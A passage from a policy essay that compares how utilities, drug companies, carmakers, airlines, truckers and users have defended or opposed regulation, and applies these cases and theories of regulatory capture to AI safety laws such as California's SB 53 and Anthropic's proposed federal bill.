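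The limits survived, as the companies wanted, but the reason EPA gave was legal precedent. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2008 that once the agency lists an industry for this kind of regulation, it can take the industry off the list only through a special procedure that excludes cost. EPA would have had to find that no plant in the category exposed anyone to a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million. Its own modelling had found a risk of 20 in a million at one oil-fired plant. EPA considered that risk acceptable, but it was too high to allow removal from the list. The agency would have struggled to repeal the limits even if every utility had asked it to. When commenters pointed to the industry's investments, EPA replied that it was not upsetting them, since precedent kept the standards in place. The companies' letters may have discouraged a more determined attempt at repeal, but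 the law is enough to explain why the limits survived.

The industry's support did not depend only on which party held power. When the Biden administration proposed to restore the rule's legal basis, most of the same groups wrote in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Revocation of the 2020 Reconsideration* (2022) that EPA was correct to do so. EPA restored that basis in March 2023 in its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023).

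#### The same companies and a stricter rule

In 2024 EPA tightened the standards. It cut the limit on filterable particulate matter (particles that a filter can catch) from coal plants by two-thirds and required every plant to measure its particles continuously. It also cut the mercury limit for plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, from 4.0 to 1.2 pounds per trillion British thermal units of heat. Companies had until July 2027 to comply, so much of the spending was still ahead of them when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

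This time the industry wanted repeal. The association of electric cooperatives and the public power association, APPA, had both signed the letters of 2018, 2019 and 2022. The cooperatives' association now asked the new administration to review the amendments, and later celebrated their removal (Christian, *EPA Repeals Mercury Rule That Threatened Critical Electric Co-op Generation*). APPA supported repealing the amendments and returning to the 2012 rule. President Trump first exempted a list of plants from the new requirements for two years, and EPA then repealed the amendments in February 2026 (*National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants*, 2026). It expects the repeal to save $670 million between 2028 and 2037. The agency still enforces the 2012 standards, which it now describes as "highly effective" (EPA, 2026). Environmental and health groups have challenged the repeal in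 court (Earthjustice, 2026).

The two positions are useful to compare because they involved the same associations, the same agency and mostly the same pollutants. One clear difference was that the companies had already paid to meet the 2012 limits but not the amended ones. Another was that the amendments were expected to bring smaller health gains, but the industry had opposed even the 2012 limits until its members had met them. Spending on compliance seems to have protected the standard that companies had already met without making them more willing to accept a stricter one. An AI developer could similarly defend SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and still resist a much shorter one.

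#### When defending a rule may not be enough

In 2025 EPA proposed to end all limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned utilities, wanted relief from the expensive parts but asked the agency to keep its authority by writing a modest rule that would survive in court (Chemnick 2025, *Industry shows tension over EPA plan to kill climate rule*). A likely motive is that utilities are shielded from certain federal lawsuits over climate damage while EPA has the power to regulate these gases (Kim 2025, *Utilities and fossil fuel industry support proposed Trump administration air pollution rollbacks*). Kim writes for a group that campaigns against the utilities, but the legal point is sound, since the Supreme Court blocked such a suit on that ground in 2011.

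In September 2026 EPA repealed most of the 2024 greenhouse standards for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest. EPA (2026) estimates that the first repeal will save up to $310 billion and that the second would save only $370 million over 20 years. Some utilities want to keep the remaining rule, and they have good reason to, because it would cost the entire power sector an average of $18.5 million a year, which is little to pay for protection against lawsuits. They have not persuaded the government, but the industry is also divided, and the electric cooperatives support complete repeal.

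### Drug companies and the authority to approve drugs

On 7 April 2023 Matthew Kacsmaryk, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that he would suspend the approval of mifepristone, an abortion drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 23 years earlier. Drug industry executives responded with an open letter defending the FDA's authority. Pfizer's chief executive signed it (CNN, 2023), and more than 300 executives had signed by 10 April (Prakash, 2023). In the letter, which the White House (2023) republished, they objected that a judge "with no scientific training" had undermined powers that Congress gave to the FDA.

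On 1 May the industry made its case to the appeals court in the *Brief of Pharmaceutical Companies, Executives, and Investors as Amici Curiae* (2023). More than 40 organisations joined it, including Pfizer, Gilead and the industry's biotechnology association, along with several hundred individuals. Together they held hundreds of drug approvals and expected to apply for many more. They said the industry spends billions of dollars a year on research, expecting the FDA to judge the results by known standards. They argued that every approval would be worth less if any judge could cancel it decades later.

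The companies strongly supported the regulator, but nobody was proposing to let them sell untested drugs. In their brief, the companies complained that the ruling would make approval *harder* by requiring trials that exactly matched the conditions on a drug's label and expensive head-to-head comparisons with other treatments. They were defending a demanding system they understood against an unpredictable one that might demand more. This is good evidence that fear of a worse rule can lead an industry to defend its regulator, but not that drug companies now support having to pay for clinical trials.

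An FDA approval is also an asset, somewhat like a taxi permit. It lets a company sell a product that competitors can't sell without their own approval, and it gives doctors a reason to trust the product. A reporting duty gives an AI developer neither benefit, though a government licence to release models could provide both.

The companies got the result they wanted, though not necessarily because of anything they did, since the federal government and the drug's manufacturer were also defending the approval throughout. The Supreme Court kept mifepristone available during the appeal, and in June 2024 it unanimously dismissed the case because the doctors who brought it had suffered no injury that entitled them to sue. Several states have continued to challenge the rules on the drug, and in 2025 the FDA began its own review of them.

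### Carmakers on both sides

Carmakers split over the rules on vehicle emissions. In 2012 the Obama administration, with most of the industry's agreement, required new cars to become roughly 5% cleaner each year until 2025. After the 2016 election the carmakers asked the new administration to relax these standards. In 2018 it went further than they wanted, proposing to freeze the standards after 2020 and to end California's power to set its own standards, which about a dozen other states followed. The companies now faced years of lawsuits without knowing which rules would apply to cars they were already designing.

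In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed separately with California to cut emissions nationwide by 3.7% a year. That October General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the federal government in court. The final federal rule of 2020 required cuts of 1.5% a year. Over five years, the original pace would have cut emissions per mile by about 23%, California's agreement by 17% and the federal rule by 7%. The four companies therefore defended a weakened version of the rule in exchange for knowing what it would require.

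The split was partly due to what each company sold. Honda sold mostly efficient cars and few heavy trucks, and Volkswagen was moving into electric cars after its scandal over falsified diesel emissions. Both could meet a strict standard more easily than Fiat Chrysler, which relied on Jeeps and Ram pickups and was buying compliance credits from Tesla. But Ford and General Motors took opposite sides even though both made most of their money from large trucks and sport utility vehicles. Toyota, which had pioneered hybrid cars, sided with the government that was weakening the standards.

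Carmakers' expectations about future politics explain some of the choices that their products don't. General Motors dropped its support for the federal side in November 2020, about three weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler followed early in 2021. In those three weeks, the rules General Motors expected to face had changed far more than its factories or models. A company that switches sides so quickly when the government changes could switch again after a later election.

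Most carmakers opposed the emissions rules on them in 2025, even though they had put tens of billions of dollars into electric vehicles, partly to meet stricter standards adopted under Biden and a Californian plan to phase out new petrol cars by 2035. Investment alone did not lead them to defend the rules. Sales of electric cars had grown more slowly than the companies had planned, and many of them were losing money on each car. General Motors, which in 2021 had set a goal of selling only emission-free cars by 2035, urged its employees to lobby senators against California's plan.

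In June 2025 Congress and the president cancelled the federal permission that California needed for the plan. A month later they cut the fine for missing national fuel-economy standards to zero, which left the standards in place without a financial penalty. In February 2026 EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Tesla had asked EPA to keep them. Tesla makes only electric cars, and in 2024 it earned nearly $2.8 billion by selling credits to carmakers that fell short of emission rules. Ford, by contrast, announced in December 2025 that it would write off about $19.5 billion, mostly on electric vehicles.

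Carmakers had probably spent more on electric vehicles than utilities had on mercury controls, so the size of the investment cannot explain why the utilities defended their rule and most carmakers did not. The important difference was the running cost. A power plant with mercury controls installed can meet the limit cheaply every year, but a carmaker has to meet its standard again with every model year, by selling cars that customers may not want at prices that may not cover their cost. Complying with an AI safety rule could resemble either case. Running an incident-reporting system is more like operating a plant's controls. Holding back a finished model until it passes its safety tests is more like the carmakers' situation, because the developer loses sales with every release, however much it has already spent on testing.

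### Airlines and truckers who lost

Airlines and trucking companies had a much larger stake in their rules than utilities or carmakers, because the rules made them money. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. It admitted no new major airline in forty years. In trucking, the Interstate Commerce Commission issued permits for particular routes and goods, and let companies set their rates together. Truckers bought and sold these permits and counted them as assets, and the Teamsters union used the lack of competition to win high wages for drivers.

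Almost everyone with a stake in the airline and trucking rules fought to keep them. Most big airlines opposed deregulation when Congress took it up in the mid-1970s. United, the largest, broke with them because the Civil Aeronautics Board had tended to give new routes to its smaller rivals. The trucking industry was less divided and could put more pressure on Congress because it had companies and union members in practically every district. Congress nevertheless deregulated the airlines in 1978 and abolished the board at the end of 1984. It removed most of the controls on trucking in 1980. Trucking companies' permits lost nearly all their value, and the only compensation was a tax deduction that Congress granted in 1981.

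In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk attribute these defeats partly to agreement among economists of very different politics that the rules raised prices without helping the public. The economists had simple evidence, since flights within California and Texas, which the federal board did not control, cost about half as much as flights of similar length between states. The industries had no equally convincing argument that the public gained from the rules.

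Political leaders also had their own reasons to support deregulation. President Ford could present it as a way to reduce government, Senator Edward Kennedy as a way to protect consumers, and President Carter as a way to fight inflation. These leaders resembled the policy-makers in Coate and Morris's model whom no contribution can sway, because they wanted credit for reform more than anything the truckers could offer. The truckers' side was willing to go as far as bribery. In 1982 a jury convicted Roy Williams, by then president of the Teamsters, of conspiring to bribe Senator Howard Cannon to obstruct the trucking bill. Prosecutors never charged Cannon, who had helped to pass the bill.

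Derthick and Quirk also emphasise that the regulators began loosening the rules before Congress did. An industry that benefits from a law usually needs only to stop Congress from changing it, and stopping a bill is much easier than passing one. But Ford and Carter appointed commissioners who believed in competition. Under the economist Alfred Kahn, the Civil Aeronautics Board used its existing powers to allow discount fares and open up routes, and the Interstate Commerce Commission soon began to grant permits freely. Blocking the bills would then have left the companies subject to hostile regulators. Some airlines came to prefer a new law because it would at least make the rules predictable, and the truckers had to ask Congress to limit the commission that regulated them.

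The two defeats show that an organised industry with a great deal to lose can fail to save a rule. Large AI developers have less to lose from the repeal of a reporting duty than truckers did from open competition, so they presumably have less reason to defend that duty. However, the repealed rules were economic ones that protected companies from competition. The federal safety rules for aircraft and trucks stayed in force, so the defeats do not show that safety rules are easy to repeal.

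### What separated the outcomes

The table compares what the industries wanted with what national political leaders wanted.

| Rule | Most of the industry | National leaders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury limits of 2012 | Keep | Reject the legal basis in 2020 but leave the limits | In force |
| Mercury amendments of 2024 | Repeal | Repeal | Repealed |
| Last greenhouse rules for power plants | Divided | Repeal | Repeal proposed |
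| FDA approval authority in 2023 | Keep | Keep | In force |
| Vehicle greenhouse standards in 2025–26 | Weaken or repeal | Repeal | Repealed |
| Airline routes and fares | Keep | Abolish | Abolished |
| Trucking permits and rates | Keep | Loosen | Loosened |

In these cases, no industry saved a rule that national leaders were determined and legally able to remove. The companies' costs and fears largely explain which side they took, but they explain much less about who won. However, the sample is small and probably understates the companies' influence, because it excludes cases in which an industry privately persuaded a minister not to propose a repeal.

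AI developers share some of the conditions that led companies in other industries to defend the rules on them. For a company with hundreds of millions in revenue, writing a safety framework and reporting incidents is cheap. But power companies were defending their investment in equipment that works for decades, while an AI developer may have to redo much of its safety testing for a model it will replace within months. Little of what it spent on testing may be worth protecting by the time somebody proposes repeal.

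A rule that gives some AI developers an advantage over their rivals is likely to divide them, as it divided the carmakers. A developer that sells to hospitals and banks may welcome a rule that makes its safety claims more believable. A duty to report models' misbehaviour would be much harder to meet for a developer that lets anybody download its models, because it cannot monitor what the copies do. Carmakers changed sides as their prospects changed, and AI companies may do so sooner because their products change much faster.

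The condition that AI developers most clearly share with these companies is fear of uncertainty. They face different laws in different states, and new proposals after every serious incident. But this fear gives them a reason to defend a law only if it reduces the uncertainty. The utilities valued EPA's authority because it protected them from certain lawsuits. SB 53 has not protected OpenAI in this way, since California sued the company while the law was in force. Developers who mainly want predictability might also accept a weaker national law in place of SB 53, much as four carmakers accepted 3.7% a year instead of 5%.

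Whether political leaders will override the developers depends on which leaders can change the rule. A president can revoke an executive order alone, and an agency can undo many of its own regulations, as EPA did with rules that utilities and carmakers had defended. SB 53 is a state statute, so no president can repeal it, and California's governor has been looking for ways to extend it. For now, those two facts probably protect the law better than support from the companies it regulates.

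## Regulatory capture: when a rule survives by serving the industry

The permit system for trucking was 45 years old when Congress loosened the controls on the industry in 1980. It met four of the argument's five premises: trucking companies had adapted to the permits, they had a stake in them, their drivers shared the gains, and both groups used their influence to keep the system. The fifth premise did not hold, because the public got very little from the permits. Regulatory capture is the usual explanation for such rules, and critics often accuse AI companies of seeking it when they ask for regulation.

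### What an accuser has to show

The best-known account of regulatory capture is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler wrote that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). He thought an industry could want subsidies, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Politicians could provide these in exchange for votes and money. Ordinary voters would rarely resist, because each lost little from any one rule and would have to spend time learning about it.

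One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits, especially where they carried freight over short distances and competed most directly with trucks. Limits were lower in those states, and higher where farmers owned many trucks. But they were also higher where the roads were better, as one would expect if legislators only wanted to protect the roads. A rule can therefore match an industry's wishes for reasons unrelated to the industry.

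Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They define capture as an industry repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, through its own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture must therefore say what the public interest requires, show that the rule departs from it in the industry's favour, and show that companies deliberately took actions that caused at least part of this departure. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no rule, and weak if the rule does less good than it should but is still better than nothing.

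Company support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule has been captured. American utilities defended the 2012 mercury limits after paying to meet them, and the limits kept reducing mercury emissions. An AI developer may also support a reporting law because the reports help it learn from its rivals' failures, and the public can benefit from the same reports. Company support is still a reason to check whether the rule serves its original purpose.

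#### Why captured rules last

A company has reason to defend a rule when customer trust, the burden on rivals and the avoidance of a harsher law are worth more to it than the cost of compliance. An industry that can reshape the rule can lower that cost or raise those benefits until the rule is worth defending. Suppose a rule costs a large developer 5 a year to obey and brings it 1 in trust and 2 in advantage over rivals, with no harsher law in prospect. The developer would gain 2 a year from repeal. If it persuaded the regulator to accept a form that the developer fills in itself, the cost might fall to 1, and the developer would gain 2 a year by keeping the rule. If it instead persuaded the regulator to demand an expensive licence from every newcomer, its advantage over rivals might rise to 6, and it would again gain 2 a year by keeping the rule, even though the rule still cost it 5.

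The self-completed form protects the public less, and the licence makes AI more expensive, but the developer will now defend either one because of the same change that damaged the rule. A rule's age is therefore poor evidence that it works, and a rule that the industry has fought for decades may work better than one the industry praises.

### How companies steer a regulator

For *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the AI industry influences policy in the United States. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Ten experts raised academic capture, in which industry influences the researchers whom policymakers rely on, and nine raised the management of information. Seven mentioned the media, and the same number mentioned status, which leads officials to defer to people they admire. The counts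 show what a small group of experts had noticed, but they don't measure how well each method worked. At the time, there was also very little American AI regulation to capture, and no state had passed a law on frontier developers.

#### Setting the agenda

Agenda-setting means influencing which proposals lawmakers consider. A company can do this by publishing a detailed plan when legislators have none, so that everyone else spends their time amending it. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new government agency that also dealt with competition and personal data, two subjects on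 which large technology companies have more to lose.

The plan has also met resistance from opponents of regulation, which shows that companies can put a subject on the agenda without controlling what happens to it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, calls the plan a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts his view that the self-regulatory label hides an ordinary government regulator.

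#### Controlling information

Regulators of frontier models need facts that mostly only the developers have. Developers decide which tests to run, which results to record and which of those to share, and officials then write rules based on what they receive. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes earlier work with a co-author showing that policymakers struggle to get information about the technology's possible harms from companies that hope to profit from it. More competition makes this even harder.

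Well-resourced companies can also overwhelm officials by sending in so much technical material that nobody else can keep up. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture." In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in public comments on 40 AI consultations by 10 American federal agencies. After removing mass mailings and attachments of less than two pages, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy against about a hundred comments they had marked up by hand. Then they compared different kinds of commenter at equal comment length.

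Businesses cited less than any other kind of organisation. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often. Companies may therefore be leaving the formal argument to the associations that represent them. Businesses also did not cite their own work unusually often. Of the 38 commenters who made 55% of all self-citations, only 10 were businesses.

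These results count against the idea that AI companies are overwhelming regulators with technical literature. The companies could still have an advantage, because a developer that keeps its test results private will also cite few sources. The study covers only public submissions to agencies, and Tran and colleagues note that the industry has a much larger advantage over other groups in lobbying, in the media and in testimony to Congress. They also cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may quote a company at length mainly to protect itself in court.

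#### Moving between companies and government

A government that wants to regulate frontier models needs people who understand them, and many of those people work for the companies that build them. An official who hopes for a job at a developer may go easy on it. One who came from a developer may favour it unintentionally because they share its idea of what is reasonable. But tough enforcement can also make an official attractive to employers. deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that, among trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the prospect of a private job was generally associated with tougher enforcement. The pattern was less favourable among lawyers who left for firms that defend clients against the commission.

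Staff movement between government and industry was not among the six channels that Wei's experts mentioned most often, but Europe provides a well-known case. Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, then became an adviser to and shareholder in the French AI developer Mistral. In 2023 both he and the company argued against strict duties on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, and France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. The final Act imposed binding duties anyway. Cédric O had a private interest in the outcome, but France would probably have tried to protect a promising French company without his help, so it is unclear how much his move to Mistral affected the government's position.

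### Costs that newcomers cannot afford

The most common accusation against AI companies concerns fixed compliance costs, which large companies can absorb much more easily than small ones. A startup that cannot afford them may sell itself to a larger rival, or investors may decline to fund it. The companies that would have campaigned hardest for repeal therefore never get started. Customers go to the established companies instead, which gives those companies more money and more reason to defend the law.

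Callander thinks the damage can extend to the technology itself. The first companies in a market are the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for standards that suit their technical approach. A newcomer with a very different design risks having these companies use the standards against it, so it copies their approach and tries to do it better. For example, if a law prescribed tests written for chatbots, a developer of a safer but unfamiliar kind of system might be unable to pass them.

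Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should rarely write laws for a particular technology. Fraud, negligence and contract law already apply to AI companies, and no single industry can easily shape these laws to its advantage because they apply to everyone. Relying on them would avoid most barriers to entry. But a negligence suit usually comes after the harm, when it may be of little use if the accident has killed many people or bankrupted the company responsible.

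The more common solution is to exempt small developers, as California partly does by setting a revenue threshold for its fines. Exemptions based on computing power are less reliable, as Ball (2025) explains in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A fixed threshold covers only the largest developers at first, but smaller companies eventually cross it as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a training run that costs $20 million today will cost $4.8 million in four years. Ball would rather regulate companies than individual models.

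### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding federal rules on frontier developers. The essay by Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
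- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access close to an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones. Safety work would be exempt.
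- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety.

Most of the burden would be ongoing, because the evaluators would stay and each major model would require new risk assessments and another wait. Anthropic would bear this burden too, but it has already begun working with embedded evaluators and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A law would therefore require less change from Anthropic than from a rival that had done neither. Anthropic's position resembles that of the polluter in Grey's model that buys clean technology and then lobbies for a tax on its competitor.

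Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs but the many companies building small custom models could not (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Amodei's essay limits the rules to frontier companies, so Sacks pointed instead to a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Sacks said the bill's threshold was about a hundredth of what leading models now use (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

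A financial test would answer much of this objection. The policy framework that Anthropic published in June used the same 10^25 computing threshold, but covered only developers that also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt even if its model exceeded the computing threshold. Sacks said in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). So the two men disagree less about the rules than their language suggests, and much of the remaining dispute is about which companies the rules should cover.

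#### The test applied to Sacks's charge

Sacks can show action more easily than anything else Carpenter and Moss require. Anthropic drafted a bill and gave it to congressional offices, and it spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). But Congress has not passed the bill, so Anthropic has not yet redirected any federal rule, and Sacks could prove at most an attempt for now.

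Whether the rules would serve the public depends on how dangerous smaller models are. If they are nearly harmless, a low threshold imposes costs on startups for no good reason. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially ones that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards. If the advocates are right, a low threshold serves the public, even though it also serves Anthropic. Sacks has shown that the bill could reduce competition, but not that this harm would outweigh the protection.

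The evidence of intent is weaker. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that began this campaign, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's advocacy had brought accusations of capture and said the company had tried to put caution before speed. A company seeking capture would say the same, so it is more informative that Amodei does not ask for some of the things such a company would want. His November essay says that obeying the law should not shield a developer from lawsuits and that states should be free in most areas to go further than Congress, according to extracts discussed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

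#### The test applied to Anthropic's defence

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, quotes Amodei's reply to the charge, which is that Anthropic never intended to hamper small companies and that the regulation it supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier developers. Even if this is true, it deals with only one kind of capture. A rule can also serve the largest companies by requiring too little of them, and the draft bill gives more reason to worry about that.

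Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only a federal judge in Washington could order the suspension, at the Commerce Department's request. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains. The November essay is stronger on nearly every point where the two overlap.

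Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that policymakers had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill, that some of Amodei's proposals were too new to include, and that the company would revise the section on state laws. He also said that some members of Congress would not support a bill that placed no limit on regulation. These claims are plausible, and if they are true, the draft is a compromise.

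The requirement for a judge is similarly ambiguous. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Anthropic had an obvious private reason to want a judge involved next time. But the public might want one too, since legal scholars cited by Ramzanali and Lenhart consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent and less accountable than a statute.

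Neither side has proved its case, but on balance the draft bill's weakness deserves more concern than its effect on startups. Congress could protect startups by adding a sentence about revenue, but raising the standard for frontier companies would mean changing the parts of the bill that matter most to the company that wrote it. Sacks's position should face the same test, since venture capitalists fund the kind of startups he wants to protect. Neither that interest nor Anthropic's proves what motivates Sacks or Amodei.

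### Weak rules, or none

Wei and colleagues found that experts worried mainly about capture that would leave AI unregulated, weakly regulated, or regulated with too much emphasis on some goals. Carpenter calls the use of industry influence to weaken or remove regulation "corrosive capture". Corrosive capture is almost the reverse of what Stigler described, because the companies want less regulation.

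Callander explains how this could happen as a race between what policymakers learn and how powerful the industry becomes. Policymakers learn what AI does mostly by watching people use it, so they learn faster as the industry grows. But a larger industry also has more money, more employees and more voters who depend on it. Suppose a legislature needs five years to learn which rule is right, and the industry needs four years to become strong enough to block any rule it dislikes. By the time the legislature knows the right rule, the industry will have been able to block it for a year. As an example of this political power, Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which used the wealth of its largest companies to become the biggest political donor of the 2024 American elections.

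Acting early risks the entrenchment that worries Ziosi and colleagues, but Callander's suggestion partly avoids it. A legislature could create an AI agency before the industry is strong and let the agency decide the details as it learns. The authority to regulate would then last, but the rules could change. He accepts that companies might capture the agency as well. He is more hopeful about a divided industry, because rival companies then oppose one another in politics and reveal what they know while lobbying.

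The AI industry is already somewhat divided, and its largest companies have not simply acquired the regulation they asked for. OpenAI's leaders and Hassabis quickly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but VandeHei and Allen observe that there was still no new law eleven weeks later. This does not fit well with the simplest version of Stigler's theory. Some companies may ask for strict rules because doing so carries little risk while Congress seems unlikely to act.

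A strong rule can be harder to pass when a weak one already exists. Companies can comply with the weak rule so easily that they have no reason to seek its repeal, and legislators can point to it when somebody demands more. Compliance can also become mere paperwork. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports, but doubts that any wording could stop a determined company from evading their spirit. He reports that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its voluntary policy alongside it.

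California's threshold for catastrophic risk shows how a weak standard can spread. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from the compromise behind SB 53. OpenAI and others had opposed the stricter bill before it, but capture is hard to prove because Newsom gave a public-interest reason for his veto, objecting that the bill judged models more by their size and cost than by how people used them. The public is still better off with SB 53 than without it. But California uses the figures to help determine which incidents a developer must report, while Anthropic's draft bill would use them for a more serious purpose, to determine when the government may stop a model. The attack on Hugging Face was too small to trigger California's reporting duty, and it would probably have been too small to let the government stop a model under the draft.

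## Users: defenders of the rule or defenders of the product

Users of AI products might defend a rule that companies would rather weaken if it makes a product safer. But users also benefit from having the product cheap and always available, and these interests can conflict. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening benefits if a law makes the developer test it properly, but has a reason to oppose the law if it leads the developer to withdraw the chatbot.

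### Why large groups seldom defend what they gain

A large group with more at stake can still lose to a small one, as the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule is worth $10 a year to each of 20 million users, and repeal would be worth $10 million a year to each of five companies. Repeal would cost the users $200 million a year and bring the companies $50 million. But a user who spends an hour writing to a legislator might improve the rule's chances by one in a million, which is worth a thousandth of a cent a year to her. If other people save the rule, she benefits even if she doesn't write. A company that spends $1 million on lobbying and raises the chance of repeal by 20 percentage points can expect to gain $2 million in the first year alone.

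In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Safety rules usually impose costs on a few companies and spread small benefits across the public. Wilson thought such rules pass when a skilled advocate uses a scandal or disaster to rouse people who would otherwise ignore the issue. Public interest then fades, but the companies still bear the costs every year. The attack on Hugging Face has drawn this kind of attention to California's law, but the attention may not last.

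Large groups do sometimes defend what they have. Another political scientist, R. Douglas Arnold, argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators fear losses that voters can trace back to a particular vote. Together, these accounts suggest that people will defend a benefit if each of them would lose a lot, notice the loss, and know whose decision caused it.

### Health insurance, net neutrality and Uber

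The Affordable Care Act of 2010 brought health insurance to roughly 20 million Americans. Its supporters expected those people to protect it, much as Americans over 65 protect Medicare, their public insurance programme. This coalition of beneficiaries was slow to form, and *Unraveling from Within?* calls its absence the law's fundamental political puzzle. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's polls, the law became clearly more popular than unpopular only in 2017, when Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency and could repeal it. People seem to have responded more to the prospect of losing insurance than to gaining it.

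This loss met all three conditions. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill the House passed in May 2017 would leave 23 million more people uninsured by 2026, and every senator would have to vote on repeal by name. On 28 July the Senate rejected the last version by 51 votes to 49. The associations of hospitals, doctors and retired people had also opposed repeal, and the margin was narrow, so nobody can say how much the newly insured contributed to its defeat. Jacobs and Mettler caution in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* that a policy does not always build its own support, because partisanship and distrust of government can offset what people gain from it.

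In December 2017 Congress cut the Affordable Care Act's penalty for going without insurance to zero. The penalty was meant to hold down premiums by bringing healthy people into the insurance market, but few people thought they would miss it. The law's beneficiaries had helped to protect their own coverage, but not the unpopular penalty that supported it. Most duties on AI developers are more like the penalty than the coverage, because few users would expect to miss them.

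The net neutrality rules of 2015 prevented internet providers such as Comcast and Verizon from blocking websites, slowing them down, or charging them for faster delivery. Days before the Federal Communications Commission voted on repeal, the Program for Public Consultation's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality* (2017) reported that 83% of registered voters opposed it, including 75% of Republicans. The 1,077 respondents read a briefing and the best arguments on each side before answering. The commission repealed the rules on 14 December anyway. *Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists*, a follow-up survey of 997 voters, found that opposition had risen to 86%.

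The repeal of net neutrality rules threatened each user with a loss that was small, gradual and hard to identify. If a film loaded slowly in 2019, the viewer couldn't tell whether to blame the repeal, the provider's equipment or their own router. The five commissioners who decided on the repeal were unelected, and they couldn't easily tell how strongly the public felt. New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the commission were fake, with millions on each side. Public support had more effect in California, where the legislature passed its own net neutrality law in 2018.

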